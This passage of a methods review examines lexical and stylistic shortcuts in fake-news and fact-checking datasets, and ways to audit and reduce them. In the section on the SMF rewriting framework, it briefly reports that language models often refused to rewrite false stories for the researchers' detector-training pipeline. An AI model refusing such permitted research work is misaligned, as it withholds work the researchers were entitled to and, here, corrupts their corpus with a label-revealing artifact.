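This success is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that has learned almost nothing can score well on an unbalanced test set. The model used 50 words, and only 12 to 26% of the titles in those two corpora contained any of them, so it must have given most titles the same default label. About 75% of the FakeNewsNet titles and 66% of the COVID-19 ones are real. If F1 was computed for the real class, labelling everything real would score about 86% on FakeNewsNet and 80% on the COVID-19 corpus.

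The results show that the model with the best score on a random split often doesn't score best on unseen publishers, topics or corpora. They don't support a general rule that transformers are more fragile.

### What a fall cannot show

Hoy and Koulouri tried to hold the topic and period constant by choosing four corpora of political news, mostly about the 2016 US election. They trained 30 combinations of features and classifiers on each. Models trained on ISOT averaged 95% accuracy on ISOT and 52% on the other three. Models trained on the Kaggle competition corpus fell from 90% to 36%.

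A score of 36% is well below chance, so the cues the model learned must have pointed to the wrong label. To find them, Hoy and Koulouri used LIME, a method that scores each word's influence on a single prediction. "Hillary", "2016" and "October" pushed the model trained on one corpus towards "fake" and the model trained on the Kaggle corpus towards "real". This is consistent with lexical shortcuts, since the same words can't be evidence of falsehood in one set of election stories and of truth in another.

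A simpler possible explanation is that Hoy and Koulouri reversed the labels in the Kaggle corpus. They read label 0 as fake and label 1 as true, but the words they then found typical of its fake articles include "Mr", "Ms", "York" and "percent", which look more like the house style of the New York Times. Kishi and colleagues used the same competition data, and their model transferred to ISOT with a macro F1 of 0.816. If Hoy and Koulouri did reverse the labels, 36% would become 64%, and the names would be associated with the same class in both corpora. Their paper does not settle the matter, but an auditor who sees a score far below chance should check the label coding before looking for a deeper cause.

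Even when the labels are correct, testing on a different corpus changes several things at once. Dell'Oglio and colleagues list topic, type of text, source, date and the meaning of the labels, and say their experiments can't separate the causal effects of these differences. Two of their datasets count satire as real, and LIAR-PLUS counts half-true statements as real. A model that detected falsehood perfectly would still be marked wrong wherever the definitions differ. The broad pattern held when the researchers repeated one analysis without the satire datasets, but that removes only one difference in definition. Class balance changes too, as it did with the COVID-19 tweets.

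A fall is therefore consistent with lexical shortcuts without isolating them. It also doesn't matter much for someone who only needs to know whether a detector will work on new texts, because a detector that fails there is useless whatever the reason. An auditor who wants to blame particular words needs a few more comparisons:

1. Train the same model on the target corpus as well. If it also does badly there, as on LIAR, the task is hard and the fall says little.
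2. Report the score from giving every text the same label, and use ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of fakes.
3. Cut long texts to the length of the short ones, in training as well as testing, to see how much of the fall remains.
4. Compare the original corpus's class-specific words with those of the target corpus, and check which have changed sides.
5. Divide the target texts into those that contain such words and those that don't. If the errors gather in the first group, and masking the words there removes many of them, the words are a likely cause.

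The last comparison works only for shortcuts that consist of particular words. In ISOT, the classes differ in overall writing style, so a model can label a text fake because it lacks features of Reuters style, and the text then contains no word to mask.

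## Reducing the shortcut in the data and in training

An auditor who finds a lexical shortcut can clean the texts, collect different ones, change how the classifier trains on them, or stop using the corpus's labels for training. Cleaning usually takes the least work, but it can only remove text. A corpus such as ISOT lacks true and false stories from the same publisher, and adding them requires new texts.

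### Cleaning the texts

Cleaning removes easily identified traces of how the articles were collected, such as datelines, subject labels, photo credits and repeated articles. For ISOT, Verma dropped the subject and date fields and deleted the dateline and every other mention of Reuters from both classes. Deleting the name only from the real articles would have left a few fake ones as the only texts that mention the agency. Verma then removed duplicates before splitting the data, comparing the cleaned texts so that copies differing only in their dateline counted as one.

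This removed about 6,000 articles, most of them fake, which lowered the share of fakes from 52% to 46%. An auditor has to recalculate the baselines after such a step, because labeling every article fake gives an F1 of about 0.69 on the original mix and 0.63 on the cleaned one.

After cleaning, the linear model's F1 fell by only about one point, to 0.98. Cleaning should lower the score, since it makes the score more accurate without improving the classifier. But 0.98 is still implausibly high for a model that judges truth from the article alone.

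Deleting the strongest words as well does not fully remove the shortcut, because weak cues add up. Suppose an article has 30 words that are each only 1.3 times as common in its own class as in the other. If the words occurred independently, deleting ten of them would only lower the odds for the right label from about 2,600 to 1 to about 190 to 1. Deleting all 30 would remove these cues, but when the classes differ in their whole style of writing, the list of words to delete soon includes much of the vocabulary that the story needs. Verma concludes that filtering words cannot produce a version of ISOT without such traces.

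Masking a whole category of words is a cruder version of the same remedy. Kato, Yang and Ikeda (2022), in *Domain Bias in Fake News Datasets*, replaced every noun with a marker in FakeNewsAMT, the corpus whose fake stories crowd workers wrote. They trained BERT on four of the corpus's six subjects, used a fifth for validation and tested on the sixth. Average accuracy was 81.5% with the nouns and 80.1% without them. They note that Murayama's team had improved accuracy on corpora from other periods by masking names. Names were a shortcut in those corpora, but the real and fake stories in FakeNewsAMT mention the same people and companies, so there was little shortcut for masking to remove.

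### Collecting texts that differ mainly in truth

Zhou and colleagues advise collectors to take articles directly from news outlets, to vary the sources, topics and dates, and to label individual articles where they can. Ideally, each publisher, topic and month in a corpus would have both true and false stories, though this takes a lot of checking. The BuzzFeed articles that Potthast's team studied come close for a few hyperpartisan outlets. Writing style failed to separate true from fake stories there, which suggests that much of the usual score comes from differences in where articles come from.

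Commissioning the false stories is quicker. Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues built FakeNewsAMT this way in *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2017). They took 40 news excerpts on each of six subjects from mainstream websites and checked them against other sources. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write a false version of each. Workers had to keep the topic, length and names, imitate a journalist's style and avoid anything unrealistic. Each could submit only one story, so a classifier could not learn one prolific writer's habits, as it could in the Urdu corpus that a few journalists wrote.

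The matching worked well for topic and length. Fake stories average 132 words and real ones 139, and the corpus passed the 40-word test that Thibault and colleagues ran. But professional newsrooms wrote all the real stories, and crowd workers wrote all the fake ones. In one pair, the real story reports that the Nintendo Switch console will cost $299, and the fake one reports a promotional price of $99. The fake story also has two features unrelated to the price, the error "it's new" for "its new" and an ending that urges readers to "rush out and get yours today".

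Pérez-Rosas and colleagues thought the workers had imitated reporters successfully. Yet their best classifier for FakeNewsAMT used only readability features, such as the number of long words and syllables. These features don't measure whether the console costs $299. They could reflect a real tendency for invented stories to be simpler, but they could equally reflect the difference between reporters and crowd workers, and the corpus can't separate the two.

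Kato and colleagues tested whether pairing helps a classifier on unseen subjects. They built ten training sets of 80 real stories with their own fake versions, and ten of the same size in which no fake story had its real counterpart:

| Test subject | Accuracy, paired training (%) | Accuracy, unpaired training (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 81.7 | 74.5 | 0.045 |
| Education | 68.5 | 63.6 | 0.028 |
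| Politics | 73.9 | 68.4 | 0.076 |
| Entertainment | 67.3 | 62.3 | 0.014 |
| Sports | 82.2 | 77.3 | 0.307 |
| Technology | 76.6 | 70.3 | 0.008 |

Pairing raised scores by five to seven points in every subject, and Kato and colleagues count four of the six differences as significant. With a Bonferroni correction for six tests, only the difference in technology would remain significant, and barely. Some of the gain comes from avoiding bad runs. In sports, two of the ten unpaired runs scored 61%, while the worst paired run scored 76%.

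Their explanation is plausible. A name that occurs in both a real and a fake story doesn't help predict the label, so the model has to learn something else. However, the real stories on the unseen subject also came from reporters and the fake ones from crowd workers, so the model may have learned to tell the two groups' writing apart. A stronger test would use fake stories from other writers, or have crowd workers rewrite the real stories too, without changing the facts.

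Naturally occurring pairs have their own problems. For the Celebrity corpus, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues matched false gossip with accurate articles, but found that some accurate ones merely denied the rumour, as in "Aniston did NOT get into fight with husband". They replaced that article with one about the couple enjoying dinner. Keeping such denials could have made "not" a sign of truth, but the replacement changes the subject, which weakens the match. The accurate articles are also much longer, averaging 709 words compared with 399 for the false ones.

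Some dataset designs make the writer's habits less useful for predicting the label. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes VitaminC, which pairs a claim with two similarly worded pieces of evidence, one supporting it and one contradicting it, so the claim's wording can't determine the label. *MisSpans* (2026), which builds on FakeNewsAMT's pairs, requires models to find the false passages within a story. Recognising a crowd worker's prose would not be enough to locate them.

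### Changing how the classifier trains

When collecting new texts is too expensive, researchers can make the shortcut less rewarding in training. Schuster and colleagues did this for FEVER, where phrases such as "did not" give away refuted claims. Their method gives more weight to the examples that go against the pattern:

1. Give each training example i an extra weight α⁽ⁱ⁾, which starts at zero and cannot be negative.
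2. For each phrase j and label c, compute the weighted share of the claims containing the phrase that have the label:

   bⱼᶜ = Σᵢ (1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾) [claim i contains j and has label c] / Σᵢ (1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾) [claim i contains j]

   where a bracket counts as 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not.
3. Choose the weights that minimise Σⱼ maxᶜ(bⱼᶜ) + λ‖α‖₂. The first term is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the labels. The second keeps the weights from growing too large.
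4. Train the classifier as usual, but multiply its error on example i by 1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾.

Reweighting the training claims can weaken the link between a phrase and a label. If 80 claims with a phrase are refuted and 20 are supported, giving each supported claim a weight of 4 means the phrase no longer predicts the label. In FEVER, which has three labels, reweighting lowered the share of refuted claims from 83% to 35% for "did not" and from 90% to 33% for "yet to". BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs, where wording alone gives 50%, rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%.

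*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports larger gains from a method called product of experts, which adds a second model that sees only the claim. During training, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose the claim-only model gives "refuted" 90% and "supported" 10% because the claim contains "did not", while the main model gives each label 50%. The combined probability of "refuted" is then 90%. If the claim is refuted, the training penalty is only −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, so the main model learns little from an example whose label can be guessed from the claim's wording. If the claim is supported, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and the main model learns a lot. At test time, the main model is used alone.

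In fake-news corpora, an auditor often can't say in advance what the shortcut is. *Learning from others' mistakes* therefore uses a small, weak transformer as the second model, trained on the same full input, on the assumption that it will pick up whatever is easiest. The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after each method:

| Method | Ordinary FEVER pairs (%) | Symmetric pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
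| Re-weighting | 86.2 → 84.6 | 58.3 → 61.6 |
| Product of experts with a claim-only model | 85.99 → 84.46 | 56.49 → 66.25 |
| Product of experts with a weak model | 85.61 → 81.97 | 55.13 → 59.95 |

All three methods lower accuracy on the ordinary pairs, as expected if part of the original score came from wording. Even the best method leaves an 18-point gap between the two columns.

These methods depend on counterexamples, and ISOT has almost none. Balancing "(Reuters)" alone would require a weight of more than 2,000 on each of the nine or so fake articles that contain it. Product of experts would work no better, because a weak model classifies nearly every ISOT article correctly and would leave the main model little to learn from.

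Zhu's team applied a similar idea to names. In their posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, 3% of those mentioning Donald Trump in 2010–2017 were fake, compared with 67% in 2018. The early figure rests on only 29 posts, but the figures for other names moved just as sharply. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, train two models together. One sees only the names of people, places and organisations in a post and gives a score r_E. The other sees the full text and gives r_P. In training, the predicted probability that the post is fake is

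ŷ = σ(0.8 r_P + 0.2 r_E)

where σ turns a score into a probability. A further penalty pushes the names-only model to predict the label by itself, so that it absorbs what the names give away. In use, the program drops that model and predicts σ(r_P).

The detectors were trained on posts up to 2017 and tested on posts from 2018. With the method, BERT's macro F1 rose from 0.760 to 0.771 on Weibo and from 0.787 to 0.797 on GossipCop, averaged over ten runs. The largest gain among the five detectors was 2.6 points. On ten months of later data from a working detection system, with 40 real posts for every fake one, BERT's macro F1 rose by 0.6% in relative terms. The method also masks or deletes random words and names during training, and the results don't separate the effect of this from the effect of the second model.

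The method produces small gains and addresses only the diachronic bias that Murayama's team described. Zhu and colleagues regard writing style as a more general signal than names. In ISOT, though, style is the shortcut, so shifting a model's reliance from names to style could leave it just as dependent on where an article came from.

*Truth over Tricks* presents a remedy for style called SMF, short for Shortcut Mitigation Framework. A language model rewrites every text before the detector trains on it, and rewrites new texts in the same way before the detector classifies them. It can paraphrase the text, summarise it so that mainly the factual content remains, or put it in a neutral form, for instance with neutral sentiment. The table shows BERT's average accuracy on the 16 datasets with planted cues. Without any planted cue it was 78.1%:

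| Planted cue | No rewriting (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Summary (%) | Neutral form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3 | 38.8 | 44.1 | 29.9 |
| Sentiment | 9.1 | 14.7 | 40.0 | 34.9 |
| Tone | 8.8 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| Word choice | 7.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Writer's age | 73.4 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Writer's gender | 74.3 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

The improvements are large, but the test reverses the planted cue, so a detector that scores below 50% still mostly follows it. Scores are below 50% for sentiment and general rewriting with every method the researchers used. Where the cue was almost absent, as with age and gender, rewriting lowered scores by two to four points, possibly because it sometimes changed the facts.

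A summary also keeps the names, topic and date, so SMF doesn't address shortcuts based on them. And language models sometimes refuse to rewrite false stories. When the researchers planted the age and gender cues, the model often gave replies such as "I cannot rewrite the passage as it contains misinformation". If such replies stayed in the corpus in place of the stories, they would be a nearly perfect sign of the fake class.

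### Dropping the corpus's labels from training

A prompted language model isn't trained on a corpus's labels, so it can't learn shortcuts from them. It may have learned in pretraining to associate Reuters with reliable news, but any error this causes doesn't depend on the corpus. A search tool gives the model evidence that the article alone usually lacks.

At least half of the claims that Thibault's annotators judged need such a search, so a detector that scores well on them from the text alone is either guessing well or using a shortcut. Thibault and colleagues also ran GPT-4-0125, a model from January 2024, on 24 claim datasets, with and without web search. These are its F1 scores on the six datasets that failed their 40-word test:

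| Dataset | Forest with 40 words (%) | GPT-4, no search (%) | GPT-4 with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFND | 82.2 | 42.0 | 56.5 |
| MM-COVID | 77.1 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| TruthSeeker2023 | 66.8 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Twitter16 | 66.4 | 55.8 | 49.2 |
| Twitter15 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 57.7 |
| CoAID | 60.9 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

The forest's scores aren't strictly comparable with GPT-4's, since the examples may have been selected differently. Still, a classifier that sees 40 words and no evidence shouldn't beat GPT-4 with a search engine by 26 points, as the forest does on IFND. A prompted model's lower score can therefore be more realistic.

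Search made almost no difference on average across all 24 datasets (64.6% with it and 65.0% without), which is surprising if half of the claims need it. One likely reason is that GPT-4 had already seen many of the claims, or their fact-checks, in pretraining, a possibility that Thibault and colleagues raise. A search can also find the original fact-check, in which case the system looks up the verdict instead of working it out. That is useful in practice but is little evidence of how the system would handle a new claim.

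The labels are another reason. Two experts read the explanations that GPT-4 with search gave when its answer disagreed with the label. On LIAR-New, a set of political statements, they agreed that 55 of 100 explanations were valid. For the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place", the model's explanation was that Vietnam is a country. These baselines are several generations out of date, so they are better evidence about the datasets than about current models.

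In their 2026 conference paper *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared fine-tuning with several kinds of prompting on ten datasets in five languages, and for the language models, fine-tuning did better than prompting in 28 of 33 cases. On FakeNewsNet, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.945. The best prompted model had an F1 of 0.623 and an accuracy of 68%, lower than the 74% it would have reached by labeling everything true.

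But they tested each model on the dataset it had trained on, and the FakeNewsNet texts average only 17 tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a headline. Zhou's team had found that celebrity names correlate with the "unreliable" label in those headlines, so a fine-tuned model, unlike a prompted one, can learn this pattern from the labels. The experiment also covered only small open models because the researchers' hardware could not run larger ones.

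The ten-dataset comparison by Dell'Oglio's team fits both results, since prompted Qwen3 did worse on average than DeBERTa trained on the dataset being tested but better than DeBERTa trained on other datasets. Fine-tuning therefore looks like the better choice when new texts will come from the same sources as the training texts, and prompting when they won't. Testing a prompted model on claims that fact-checkers examined after its training data ends would reduce the risk that the answers were in that data.

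### What to report with a score

Verma, Zhou and colleagues, and Thibault and colleagues each recommend checks that a paper could report in a paragraph or a small table. Verma's take a few minutes of computing each. Together they suggest this list:

1. **Word lists.** Give the most salient words of each class, before and after cleaning, and say which ones have no plausible connection with truth.
2. **Weak probe.** Report the scores of a bag-of-words model, of a model that sees only metadata, and of a model trained on 1–2% of the texts. Put the majority baseline beside them.
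3. **Duplicate count.** Report the share of test texts that also occur in the training set, measured before removing duplicates.
4. **Source-disjoint score.** Test on publishers that are absent from training, repeat this with several assignments of publishers, and give the spread as well as the average. If one class has a single publisher, say so and use unseen topics instead.
5. **Class mix.** Give the share of fakes in every test set, and add average precision and an F1 on a matched mix when the shares differ.
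6. **Examples.** Read at least 25 correct and 25 wrong predictions, chosen at random, and publish them with their labels.
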